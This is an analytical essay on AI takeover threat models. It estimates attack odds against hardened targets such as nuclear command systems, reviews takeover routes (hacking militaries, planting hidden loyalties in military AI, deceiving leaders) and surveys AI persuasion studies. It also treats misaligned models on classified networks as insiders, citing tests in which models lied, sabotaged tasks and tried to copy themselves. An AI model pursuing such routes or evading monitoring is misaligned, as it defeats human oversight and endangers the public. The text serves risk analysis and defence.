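The formulas can be chained, with the chance of each step conditional on the earlier ones succeeding. All the inputs below are illustrative.

Suppose a criminal emails 100 employees at a company, and each email has a 5% chance of success. The criminal then has a 99.4% chance of getting a foothold. Suppose also that half the time, the criminal reaches a valuable system before anyone intervenes, and that in half of those cases, the criminal gets paid or steals something worth having. The overall chance of success is then about 25% per company. A criminal who doesn't mind which company the attack succeeds against can try ten, which raises the chance of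 at least one success to about 94%.

For the hardened target, suppose the attacker wants an isolated system to do something that two officers must approve.

| Step | Chance of this step | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| Emailing 100 staff gives a foothold on the ordinary network | 99.4% | 99% |
| The attacker infects someone who carries files to the isolated network before a report ends the campaign | 10% | 9.9% |
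| The program crosses over and runs | 20% | 2.0% |
| Both officers accept a false instruction (*p* = 1%, *c* = 10%) | 0.11% | 0.002% |
| The effect lasts long enough despite monitoring | 50% | 0.001% |

The result is about 1 in 92,000 per campaign, compared with 1 in 4 for the company, even though the staff who receive the emails are equally easy to fool in both chains.

Theft is much easier than control, because a thief doesn't need the officers. If a program that has reached the isolated network has a 50% chance of getting data out, the chance of a successful theft is about 1%, roughly 900 times the chance of control. This is consistent with the public record, which includes many stolen secrets and no unauthorised nuclear launches. But the inputs are invented, so the calculation can't establish the size of the difference.

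Some sabotage avoids the officers too. Stuxnet directly changed the instructions that ran the centrifuges, so nobody at Natanz had to approve anything. Hartman explains that it also hid the change from the plant's staff. Operators saw normal readings on their screens, and engineers who checked the control program saw the original version. If software can do the damage itself, the chain loses the approval step and much of the monitoring step.

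### Which inputs matter most

The next table changes the inputs to the hardened chain and leaves everything else as it was.

| Change | Chance of control |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 92,000 |
| Emails succeed 10% of the time instead of 5% | 1 in 92,000 |
| Emails succeed 1% of the time | 1 in 145,000 |
| The attacker always infects a carrier before a report | 1 in 9,200 |
| The officers never react as one | 1 in 1 million |
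| The officers always react as one | 1 in 10,000 |
| A false instruction fools each officer 10% of the time | 1 in 5,300 |
| It fools each officer 10% of the time and they always react as one | 1 in 1,000 |

Doubling the success rate of the phishing emails makes no visible difference, because the attacker was already almost certain to get a foothold. Yet the phishing rate is the best-measured number in the chain and the one people quote most. The result depends more on how easily an attacker can fool the officers, whether the officers all react the same way, and whether the attacker can reach the right carrier unnoticed. There are hardly any data on these three inputs.

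Multiplying the average success rates for each step can also give too low an answer, because an attacker good enough to pass one step is more likely to pass the next. Suppose one attacker in ten is skilled and passes each of three steps half the time, while the other nine pass each step 1% of the time. The average chance of passing a step is 5.9%, and cubing that gives 0.02%. The true chance that a randomly chosen attacker passes all three is 1.25%, about 60 times higher, and nearly all of it comes from the skilled attacker. Average rates from mass phishing are therefore a poor guide to the most capable attackers, even if every average is correct.

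The chain covers only one route, and an attacker will look for an easier one. If another approach, such as misleading a leader into giving a genuine order, worked 0.1% of the time, it would be about 90 times as likely to succeed as an attack through the whole chain. Better security on the first route would then hardly change the total risk.

Bunn and Sagan give an example of how attackers can choose the weakest point. At a Russian nuclear institute, staff leaving the vault had to pass through two radiation detectors, an American one and a less sensitive Russian one. On Thursdays, radiation from work in the next building set off the American detector, so the institute turned that detector off. A thief who knew this would come on a Thursday, so the detector's average performance over the week would be irrelevant.

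### Secrecy, selection and detection

All the rates in the comparison table come from attempts that somebody noticed and disclosed, except the rate from the company test, where the testers counted every email. Suppose attackers make 10,000 attempts and 100 succeed, a true rate of 1%. If the public hears about ten of the successes and ten of the failures, the success rate will appear to be 50%. If it hears about ten of the successes and all of the failures, the rate will appear to be 0.1%. Whether the apparent rate is too high or too low depends on whether successes or failures are more likely to become known, and this differs between kinds of attack.

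Some successful attacks are never made public. When the nuclear regulator's compromises came to light in 2014, Nextgov reported that federal agencies had to disclose breaches only if there was evidence that personal information had been exposed. This may be one reason we know so much about the 2007 Oak Ridge breach, in which attackers stole a database containing visitors' Social Security numbers. Federal agencies recorded 46,160 security incidents in 2013, many of them probably minor, and the public heard about only a handful.

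Other successes are hidden because the victims don't notice them. Borja cites a 2018 report by a US government watchdog in which testers used fairly simple tools to take control of new weapon systems and mostly went unnoticed. She also notes that Pentagon advisers found nobody had yet done a full cyber inspection of the American nuclear arsenal beyond its land-based missiles. Both findings make a lack of known intrusions less reassuring, though neither shows that an enemy got in.

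Historians sometimes correct the record decades later. The blog post *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons* quotes Sagan's judgment that the organisations controlling American nuclear forces in the Cold War performed "with less success than we knew" but better than anyone should reasonably have expected.

Unreported failures, by contrast, make the estimated success rates too high. A clerk who hangs up on a fraudulent caller may never mention it, and an intelligence service has no reason to publish a list of the people who turned it down. In the 2007 attack on the nuclear laboratories, about 1.0% of the messages sent to Oak Ridge succeeded, but adding the roughly 1,000 unsuccessful messages that Lawrence Livermore described to ABC News halves the rate to 0.5%. If other institutions that stopped the same attackers published their counts, the rate would fall further.

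Known attacks on some hardened targets may also be rare for reasons that have little to do with their defences. A government might find a way into a rival's command system and save it for a war, or leave the system alone because discovery could start one. If so, there are no known seizures partly because those governments didn't want to attempt them, and an attacker with different aims might do better than the record suggests. But an attacker who had never tried could also find the target harder than expected.

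Even a complete record would show only how defences performed against the attackers in it. Bunn criticised the idea that guards have a fixed level of effectiveness, since guards who reliably beat three armed attackers may be hopeless against ten. American nuclear sites therefore plan their defences around a specified number and quality of attackers, and weapons facilities have to assume a larger attacking force than power plants do.

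Realistic tests could provide some of the missing figures, because testers can count their failures as well as their successes. Bunn recommended such tests for nuclear sites, in the form of mock attacks designed by people independent of the guards. Events at Y-12 had already shown why independence matters. Until 2003, its guard contractor earned top scores and $2.2 million in bonuses in such exercises. Investigators later found that managers had told the guards up to three weeks ahead which buildings the mock attackers would target and how many there would be.

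## Which hardened targets an AI takeover would require

The difficulty of seizing a nuclear command system matters for an AI takeover only if the takeover requires seizing one. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) describes takeover as humanity losing control over its own future, which people could survive. "Loss of control" is a broader term. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a report by the American research organisation RAND, uses it for any case in which human oversight fails to constrain a general-purpose AI, with potentially catastrophic results. An AI that escaped its developers and shut down some power stations would fit RAND's definition even if humanity kept control over its future.

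### What each route needs

Some published routes to an AI takeover involve nuclear weapons. An AI might seize them, trick a leader into using them, or make a rival's weapons useless from outside. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, describe technology that reveals hidden submarines and AI that locates every mobile launcher. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) adds new defences against nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks that completely disable a country's ability to retaliate. Both works mainly discuss governments that use AI against each other, but an AI acting for itself could use the same tools.

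Other routes to takeover use conventional forces. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) names four ways to take over the AI systems that control a future military: political subversion, backdoors, instructions inserted by insiders, and hacking. Hacking would be especially attractive because the attacker could gain control of the weapons instead of just destroying them.

| Route | What the AI must control or influence | Protected system it must get into |
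|---|---|---|
| Launch nuclear weapons without permission | Weapons, codes and crews | Nuclear command system |
| Deceive a leader into a nuclear attack | The leader, or the warnings the leader receives | Possibly none |
| Make a rival's nuclear weapons useless | Research, sensors and factories | None, unless it does this by hacking |
| Hack an automated military | Robots, drones and their software | Military control systems |
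| Plant hidden loyalties in military AI | The training of that AI | An AI company |
| Build an army in secret | Factories, robots and money | Probably none |
| Release engineered diseases | Laboratories, and people or robots to spread the diseases | Probably none |
| Win the trust of those in power | Advice to governments and companies | None |

Of the eight routes, only the first always requires control of a nuclear command system, and five may not require breaking into any hardened target.

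No table can cover every route to a takeover. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) calls it futile to try to predict how a superintelligent AI would defeat us, just as we can't predict the moves of a chess program that we know will win. But we do know the rules the chess program must follow, and we similarly know that any AI will need computers and electricity, and at first people to maintain them.

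### RAND's study of extinction

RAND's *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, published in May 2025, examines whether an AI could kill everyone through nuclear war, disease or climate change, not whether it would want to. Michael Vermeer, the scientist who proposed the study, explains it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* He worked with an engineer and a mathematician, and they tried to disprove the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat.

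They concluded that some people would most likely survive even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 nuclear warheads. Humans live in too many places for the explosions to reach them all, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the farmland. Detonating the warheads over the areas with the most fuel to burn would still produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs.

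The other two methods, pathogens and changing the climate, looked more dangerous. The team thought someone could probably design a combination of pathogens that killed nearly everyone, as long as the AI could also reach communities that had isolated themselves. Even a disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. A few hundred megatons of gases much more potent than carbon dioxide could make the whole planet uninhabitable.

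The team identified four things an AI would need in order to cause extinction by any of these methods:

- the objective of causing extinction
- control over the physical systems that create the threat, such as missile launchers or chemical plants
- the ability to persuade or deceive people into helping, and to hide its actions for long enough
- the ability to keep running without people to maintain it

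They concluded that an AI without all four would fail. On RAND's account, social engineering is therefore necessary for extinction but far from sufficient. Vermeer doesn't estimate how many people the AI would have to persuade, or say whether any of them would work at a hardened target.

Vermeer's nuclear finding is about what warheads can destroy. It assumes that the AI has already got past nuclear safeguards, so it isn't evidence that they work. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, the full report also considers how an AI might gain access, whether because a government deliberately gives it a role in nuclear decisions, because it misleads decision-makers with false messages or doctored technical data, or because it takes unauthorised control. The report found "no plausible way for AI to overcome existing constraints to cause extinction", but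 an AI could still overcome the constraints on launching a weapon without causing extinction.

Not everyone agrees that humanity would survive a nuclear war. Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* (2026) reports on a study in The Lancet that lists malicious use of AI and nuclear war as threats to the human species this century, though it rates the likelihood of each as low.

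### Takeover takes less than extinction

The Existential Risk Observatory replied to RAND in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*. One objection is that a superintelligent AI would have no reason to limit itself to the three methods RAND chose. A more important objection is that those who seize power seldom kill everyone they want to rule. In 1940, the Netherlands surrendered after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, or about one in every 8,000 inhabitants of the country. Once in control, an AI could take as long as it liked to do anything else it wanted, including causing human extinction.

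The ratio alone is misleading. The bombing came after days of fighting against an invading army, and the Dutch surrendered because that army could clearly do the same to other cities. An AI would need comparable force, or at least a convincing appearance of it. But the general point is right, and it changes which of RAND's four requirements matter. An AI seeking control doesn't need to aim to kill everyone. It also doesn't need to survive without human maintainers, because it can make people keep maintaining it. It still needs physical power and human help.

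An AI that depends on data centres and power stations has good reason to avoid a nuclear war. Its bigger problem is that governments could use nuclear weapons against it, or threaten to. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that leaders who see a rival close to overwhelming AI power may attack first, and point out that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. An AI attempting a takeover could face the same danger if governments recognised what it was doing.

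It might therefore want to stop a launch. An attacker trying to cause a launch has to get past every safeguard, whereas one trying to stop all retaliation has to cut every path by which an order could reach missiles, submarines and bombers, or destroy the weapons first. Because the tasks are different, eighty years without an unauthorised launch provide no evidence about how hard it would be to block an authorised one. A fault in 2010 cut off 50 American missiles for almost an hour, but it affected only part of one force.

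### How much of a military is enough

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues that a small group could use AI to seize a country without controlling most of its armed forces. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010. Some needed only a few battalions because the plotters kept everyone else from intervening.

Today's plotters need soldiers who will obey them, and soldiers in established democracies almost never will. Robots and drones that replaced those soldiers would remove this obstacle. Forethought describes four ways to exploit that:

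- **Flawed command.** A military buys AI systems that put one leader's orders above the law.
- **Secret loyalties.** Someone at an AI company trains systems that pass the military's tests but obey a hidden master.
- **Hacking.** An attacker disables some military systems and takes control of others.
- **A secret build-up.** A company with automated factories makes its own weapons faster than the government can react.

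Only hacking requires an outsider to break into the military. In the first two cases, the military itself installs the systems that cause the problem, and in the last, the attacker never accesses the military's systems. Forethought focuses mostly on human plotters, but adds that they might unknowingly rely on a misaligned AI, one with aims its makers didn't intend. Their coup could then succeed at first, before the AI took power from them.

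The argument depends on much more automation than any military had when Forethought published it in April 2025. Another difficulty is that a few battalions succeed when the other soldiers stay in barracks, which they may do because they expect the coup to win or because they don't want to shoot at their own army. They might be much readier to shoot at robots surrounding the government. Forethought answers that a plotter could make soldiers expect the coup to win by hacking the AI system that officers rely on for advice and having it tell all of them at once that the coup already had broad support. Their reluctance to fire on comrades would be harder to reproduce.

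How much force a takeover requires also determines which defences work. Forethought recommends that militaries buy AI from several independent suppliers, so that no single supplier's systems would suffice for a coup.

| Military's suppliers | Share of forces needed for a coup | Attacker's chance of getting that share |
|---|---|---|
| One | Any | 10% |
| Five equal, independent suppliers | At least three fifths | 0.9% |
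| Five equal, independent suppliers | One fifth | 41% |

Splitting the contracts makes a coup far less likely if the attacker needs most of the force, but more likely if a fifth is enough, because the attacker then has five chances to get that much. The claim about battalions therefore matters a great deal. The loyal four fifths could still fight back, which a military whose only supplier was compromised could not. The five suppliers would also need to be independent. If they all used AI from the same company to design their systems, one flaw or hidden loyalty could affect every unit.

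A coup would also win only one country. Forethought replies that if that country led the world in AI, its new rulers might be able to dominate the rest. Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025), in *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, include an "AGI Coup" among eight scenarios that they revised after interviewing 26 experts. It is one of four scenarios in which a single actor dominates AI development, and it leaves both the United States and its adversaries with less power. The researchers chose scenarios for the size of their effects, not their likelihood, so the coup's inclusion isn't evidence that experts expect one.

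### Whether hardened defenders could stop an AI

In the scenario *AI 2027*, an AI called Consensus-1 already runs much of the world when it decides to kill everyone. In mid-2030 it releases a dozen slow-acting biological weapons in major cities, waits until almost everyone is infected, and triggers them with a chemical spray. Drones then kill the few survivors.

Vitalik Buterin (2025), in *My response to AI 2027*, argued that such a clean victory was unlikely, because the scenario gives the AI extraordinary technology but leaves everyone else's defences about where they are now. By his rough estimate, better air filtering could cut the spread of an airborne disease fourfold, quick warnings to infected people threefold, and stronger immune systems by a factor of 1.5. Together, these would be an 18-fold reduction, enough to stop even measles from spreading. The defences wouldn't have to work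 perfectly, because an already powerful AI would have a lot to lose, and a high chance of even partial failure might deter it from attacking.

Buterin set three conditions for this. Local authorities that the AI doesn't control must run much of the world's physical security. The AI must be unable to hack all their defences at once. And it must not control public information so completely that nobody bothers to defend themselves.

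He thinks many people give up on the last two conditions too easily. Software developers could use AI to find flaws in their own code before releasing it, so he expects defenders to win in the long run, at least for critical systems. Against persuasion, he wants people to have their own AI, loyal to them, that checks what other AIs tell them. If it takes too long for everyone to adopt one, protecting the politicians, civil servants and programmers who make the decisions would still help a lot. Vetting and air gaps do little for an official reading a persuasive message, so this would add a new kind of protection for hardened targets.

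Commenters on Kokotajlo's post mostly questioned who would build these defences. Abram Demski pointed out that in the scenario all the best AIs belong to one coalition, which could fail to produce a defensive technology that threatened its plans, or produce a poor version. Tom Davidson, who co-wrote Forethought's coup report, suggested asking human experts for their 50 best ideas for defence and checking whether the AI had left out any good ones. Kokotajlo doubted that this would settle anything, because an AI could fund plenty of impressive projects and neglect the few that mattered, and people would disagree about whether the gaps were suspicious.

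They also disagreed about timing. Kokotajlo feared that trustworthy AI six months behind the leader would be too late. Davidson answered that a takeover might depend on physical infrastructure that takes years to build, in which case a six-month lag would matter much less. Kokotajlo conceded that a real conflict would probably be messier than his scenario, but he still thought humanity's position would be grim if the company and the US government trusted a deceptive AI.

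Another reply is that some defenders could hold out against hacking, but this would not save them. An AI that already controlled the American and Chinese economies could use both to build an army of robots and drones. France would still have to beat that army, even if no AI could break into its power grid. The AI could therefore win by ordinary military force without breaching every defender.

This is a strong argument against relying on hardened defences late in a takeover. But France is an awkward example because it has nuclear weapons. Even a vast robot army would need a way to deal with French missile submarines, such as finding them at sea, stopping the missiles or persuading the government not to fire. Hardened defences could also delay the AI and force it to act openly, which would help if anyone was still strong enough to respond.

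The reply also assumes that the AI has already gained control of the two largest economies and their armies. In *AI 2027*, it gains this control without a break-in, because corporate and political leaders come to trust it. Kokotajlo's route therefore depends most on people's decisions to hand over authority.

### AI companies as targets

Almost every route to a takeover starts with an AI evading its developer's supervision. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists abilities that AI would need to improve before doomsday was possible, including hiding its actions, evading oversight and resisting shutdown. The companies that train the most capable models are therefore a target in nearly any takeover, whether or not it later involves a military.

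An AI company has two things worth taking, its model weights and control of its computers. The weights are the numbers set in training, and anyone with a copy and suitable computers can run the model. Stealing a copy generally requires less than seizing control, but the copy comes without the company's data centres. Forethought estimates that by 2030 AI companies could run millions or even billions of copies of an AI as capable as a human expert, so control of the computers might be worth much more than the weights alone.

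A 2024 RAND report on protecting model weights defines the five levels usually used to rate their security. A company at level 1 can probably keep out amateurs. Level 2 should stop professional hackers looking for easy victims, and level 3 should stop criminal gangs and most insiders. Level 4 is meant to withstand routine operations by the most capable governments, and level 5 their highest-priority operations. A classified network has to resist foreign governments, so it should be at level 4 or 5, though the networks that agent.btz infected in 2008 clearly fell short.

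Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published one of the more detailed accounts of a company's security in May 2025. The account described more than 100 security controls, including two-person approval for access to model weights and limits on how much data could leave the company's network. These controls were meant to stop most criminals and other non-government attackers. Anthropic excluded governments that specifically target the company and the most sophisticated insiders. Its stated aim was therefore closer to level 3 than to the security of a classified facility.

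AI companies also can't easily copy a classified facility's strictest protection, the air gap. They earn money by letting customers use their models over the internet, so some computers that hold the weights must stay connected. They could isolate the computers they use for training and research, but that would slow the research.

Insiders are an even bigger problem. Forethought considers senior executives the most serious threat, because they can cite productivity to request unrestricted access and might be able to overrule the people who monitor them. Some employees already use models with few safety restrictions, and companies run new models internally for months before releasing them. Forethought wants security that would hold even against a chief executive. Intelligence agencies haven't solved this problem either, as the Ames and Hanssen cases showed, but they at least assume that a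 senior officer might be a spy.

The attackers discussed so far are people who want to steal or misuse an AI. A misaligned AI would start from a better position, because the company would already be using it internally, perhaps to write code for the next model. It wouldn't need to deceive a guard to gain access. Forethought describes how an executive could have one generation of AI build secret loyalties into the next, which would then do the same to later generations, until some of them were deployed in the military. An AI with its own aims could try the same method. Requiring two people to approve each change would make this harder, unless both relied on the same AI to explain what the change did.

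### The targets ranked

The list below ranks the targets from most to least hardened. The ranking is a judgement based on the four protections, because nobody has tested the targets against a common standard.

| Target | How hardened | Which routes need it |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear command systems | All four protections in the American system, less certain elsewhere | Unauthorised launch, and disabling retaliation by hacking |
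| Military control systems | Strong but uneven | Hacking an automated military |
| AI companies' weights and computers | Partly protected, with little isolation | Nearly all, at least at the start |
| Leaders and their advisers | Vetting or guards for some, little protection against a trusted source | Deceiving a leader into a nuclear attack, winning trust, and perhaps flawed military command |
| Commercial laboratories, factories and suppliers | Mostly like other companies | Engineered diseases and a secret army |

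Fewer routes to an AI takeover depend on the most hardened targets than on less hardened ones, so the very low chance of seizing a nuclear command system is weak evidence about the chance of a takeover by other means.

Easy targets are not enough for a takeover. Someone who hijacked commercial satellites could disrupt flights and phone networks for a while, but airlines and phone companies have backups, and disruption falls far short of lasting control. The routes that avoid hardened targets have other demanding requirements. A secret army requires factories and robots on an enormous scale, and engineered diseases require a way to reach the survivors. Gaining control through trust requires leaders to keep relying on an AI as the stakes rise.

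Two decisions could change the order. If militaries replace soldiers with AI systems from one or two companies, attackers will be able to reach the armed forces through those companies, whose security will matter as much as the military's own. If governments let AI interpret nuclear warnings, an attacker could influence a launch decision through the AI's developer without breaking into the command system.

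## How an AI attacker differs from the human attackers in the record

Every attacker in the record so far was a person, a criminal group or a government, so the success rates reflect human limits. Recruiting an agent takes an intelligence officer's time, and Stuxnet took years of skilled programming. *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, predicts that AI will make hostile groups faster, more efficient and able to work on a larger scale, but probably won't change their goals much.

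That forecast is about people who use AI. An AI pursuing its own goals might also try things that no government is known to have attempted, such as seizing a nuclear command system.

An AI could change four inputs to the earlier calculations: how often an approach succeeds, how many approaches the attacker can make, how often somebody reports one, and how far software can get without human help. Researchers have measured the first in persuasion experiments and now test the last every few months.

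### Experiments on persuasion

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with several groups of human persuaders. The team, mostly from Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people recruited online. In the first three of its four experiments, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. Nobody told participants whether they were talking to a person or an AI. A control group chatted about something non-political instead.

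| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

The debaters had several advantages. They included four world champions, they chose the topics, and the researchers paid them for about eight hours of preparation. The coaching tool then let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place.

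The AI seems to have won mainly by volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, whereas the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it only tied with the coached debaters. Conversations with more checkable claims tended to be more persuasive, and false claims worked about as well as true ones. This advantage depends on the target staying to read, so an AI would lose much of it in a short message from a stranger.

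In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average gift by 21.3 pence over the control group, while canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity raised it by 6.6 pence. But the share of people who gave anything was only 6 percentage points higher with the AI, and this result is more relevant to social engineering because agreeing to hand over a secret is more like deciding whether to give than deciding how much.

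The effects also faded. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had disappeared after about four and a half months. Such fading would be a serious problem for someone running a spy for years, but much less so for an attacker who needs a single password.

All these conversations were open attempts to persuade. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested a covert approach. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third did the same, then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved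 opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while the single open conversation moved it by 21 points.

The covert result is more relevant to an AI that hides its aims from the people it works for, and it is reassuring. But the chatbot could argue only when users raised the subject, and most people probably don't often discuss economic policy with a chatbot. An officer who used an AI every day to assess the same military threat would give it many more chances to argue.

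### Why these results face the same transfer problem

Like the company phishing rates, these results come from people in very different circumstances from staff at a hardened target. Nobody had vetted the participants or trained them to report suspicious approaches, and nobody asked them to commit a serious crime. They had also volunteered for paid surveys and so had agreed to the conversation, while someone with a clearance can ignore a stranger's message and has good reason to.

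Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that persuaders and participants were strangers communicating by text, that people who wouldn't sign up for such a study may respond differently, and that a £1 donation is a small decision. They add that an AI may be unable to reach the people it is meant to persuade, since many platforms check who their users are.

A rough calculation shows what the results would mean if they did carry over. Suppose willingness to betray an employer follows a bell curve, and one cleared person in 100,000 would already do it if a stranger asked. Kalla and his co-authors found that the open conversation moved opinion by 0.36 standard deviations, which measures the shift relative to how much people differ from one another. The same shift in willingness to betray would raise the share to about one in 21,000. The covert chatbot's shift of 0.034 standard deviations would raise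 it to only one in 86,000.

In an agency of 20,000 people, the open conversation would raise the chance of at least one person agreeing from 18% to 61%. But the AI would have to hold a long conversation with each of the 20,000, and if only 1% of them reported it, the security office would receive 200 reports. The estimate also assumes that willingness to commit treason shifts as easily as an opinion on economic policy, which is very generous to the attacker.

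Social engineering usually relies on lies, which most persuasion research does not test directly. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect, from manipulation, which deceives them. The closest evidence on deception comes from *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026). In four experiments, 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI that argued for or against it. The AI could substantially change belief in either direction, and the researchers found no consistent advantage for the truth. Participants reported more trust in AI after it had argued for the conspiracy.

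An AI can persuade people even when the facts don't support its claims. But a cleared employee who breaks a rule risks prison, whereas someone who believes a conspiracy theory faces no immediate consequences.

Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that the persuasive power AI shows in studies has not appeared in the real world, even though every political campaign and intelligence agency can now use the technology. This is a fair reason to discount the studies, but it is weaker evidence about espionage, because the people involved in a successful recruitment would keep it secret for as long as they could.

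### An AI compared with a human recruiter

None of the experiments included intelligence officers, and Hackenburg and colleagues say that experienced negotiators or salespeople might do better than the persuaders they tested. The comparison below is therefore partly a matter of judgement.

| What a recruiter needs | What an AI could do | How much survives vetting and monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Patience | Stay in touch for as long as it keeps running | Most, but a long contact leaves more for investigators to find |
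| Many contacts at once | Hold thousands of conversations | Little, if staff report approaches and someone connects the reports |
| Knowledge of the target | Read everything available about each person | Nearly all |
| Meetings in person | Nothing without a human helper | There is no advantage to begin with |
| Money or protection | Pay, if it controls money, but not offer a safe country by itself | Some, as vetting removes some people with money troubles |

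The AI's most durable advantage is probably its knowledge of the target. Intelligence services can collect the same personal information, but somebody has to read it, so they can study only a limited number of people closely. An AI could prepare for everyone in an organisation as thoroughly as a human officer prepares for one person. Vetting doesn't remove that advantage, and monitoring at work can't detect an outsider reading public records.

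An AI attacker may not be able or willing to spend years on one operation. Montes spied for 17 years, and the Cuban organisation that handled her lasted throughout. AI companies now replace their leading models within months, and the next model may not share its predecessor's aims or know what its predecessor promised. An AI that expected to be replaced would also have a reason to hurry.

Talking to thousands of people helps most when a success achieves the attacker's goal before anybody can respond, as with email. Recruitment takes longer, which gives people time to respond. If the first report ends the campaign, talking to more people doesn't improve the attacker's odds, because each one may report it. By the earlier formula, with a reporting rate of 20%, tripling a success rate of 0.1% raises the chance of succeeding before the first report only from 0.5% to 1.5%.

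An AI would also lack much of what made human recruitment work. Foreign services did best with people who already had relatives or other ties abroad. Human recruiters could also accompany their recruits, as Velazquez did when travelling to Cuba with Montes. An AI could pretend to represent a country, as any impostor can, but it couldn't sit with a frightened agent or get the agent's family across a border. These handicaps don't rule out recruitment, as the Schultz and Slater cases showed, and an AI that worked for an intelligence service, or controlled one, wouldn't have them.

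### AI models on classified networks

An AI that the government has installed on a classified network doesn't have to persuade anyone to let it in. In June 2025 Anthropic announced versions of its Claude models for US national security agencies, and some agencies were already using them for classified work. That December the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a platform that gives its staff access to commercial AI models.

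*Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026), a memorandum mainly from the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, reports that by 2026 the Pentagon had put AI models on networks at Impact Levels 6 and 7, two of its categories for classified systems. The department's GenAI.mil platform had more than 1.3 million users, and the AI agents they built on it could work with the department's most sensitive unclassified data. The NSA reportedly used limited-release models to look for exploitable flaws, and systems containing AI reportedly helped to identify targets in live operations. The memorandum describes no deployments in nuclear command systems.

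Pistillo and colleagues argue that a misaligned model on a classified network is an insider. It has an insider's authorised access, and an insider needn't intend any harm. Models have also acted harmfully in tests, by lying to their operators, sabotaging tasks, using tools they weren't supposed to use, and trying to copy themselves elsewhere. Pistillo and colleagues accept that behaviour in artificial tests doesn't establish what models will do at work. They also point out that most rules on insiders refer to "a person", so agencies may have no programme that covers a model.

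The memorandum's central argument is convincing, since the definition of an insider doesn't depend on being human. But it goes too far when it calls the risk from models "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from people, because several differences affect how well the usual protections work.

A model on an isolated network would find it harder than a human insider to get anything out. Montes got around isolation by memorising documents and going home, but a model would need a connection somebody had overlooked or a person to carry something out. An agency can also record everything a model reads and writes, although a person or an automated system then has to check the records.

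Vetting also differs for a model, which has no debts, relatives or past employers to investigate. Testers can instead put it through thousands of invented situations, which they could never do with an analyst. However, a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than it would at work.

The most worrying difference is that copies of a model are alike. Suppose an agency employs 10,000 people, each with a 1% chance of being disloyal. If those chances are independent, it should expect about 100 disloyal staff and plenty of loyal ones to notice them. Now suppose it runs 10,000 copies of one model, and there is a 1% chance that the model has a dangerous hidden aim. There is then a 99% chance that no copies are disloyal and a 1% chance that all 10,000 are. If they all are, using some copies to watch the others wouldn't help much.

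The same problem affects divided authority. In the earlier invented example, where two officers control an isolated system, an outside attacker had a 1 in 92,000 chance of success. An attacker that starts inside the isolated network has a chance of about 1 in 1,800. If both officers also relied on the same model to tell them what was happening, so that a lie always fooled both or neither, the chance would be 1 in 200.

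Pistillo and colleagues recommend testing models in conditions like those of their actual jobs, monitoring them continuously, and adding controls that would prevent harm even if a model evaded both the tests and the monitoring. Agencies already use similar measures for cleared staff. The recommended measures would work best if the monitoring did not depend on the model being monitored.

### Technical attacks that need fewer people

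An AI that can get a password or a foothold by technical means has less need to deceive anyone. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* reports that the consulting firm Booz Allen tested 18 models on this. Given one stolen employee login, Anthropic's Claude Mythos took administrator control of the network every time. It was also the only model to break in from outside without a login. The gap between models may matter less than it seems, because adding a cheap piece of software upset the ranking.

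In December 2026 AISI reported a more demanding test in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Zero Energy was its hardest cyber range, a simulated network for practising attacks. Earlier ranges had contained a weakness for the models to find, but Zero Energy had none that its designers knew of, and it followed many practices that security experts recommend. According to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026), AISI spent five months on the range with the security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed the design.

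| OpenAI model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

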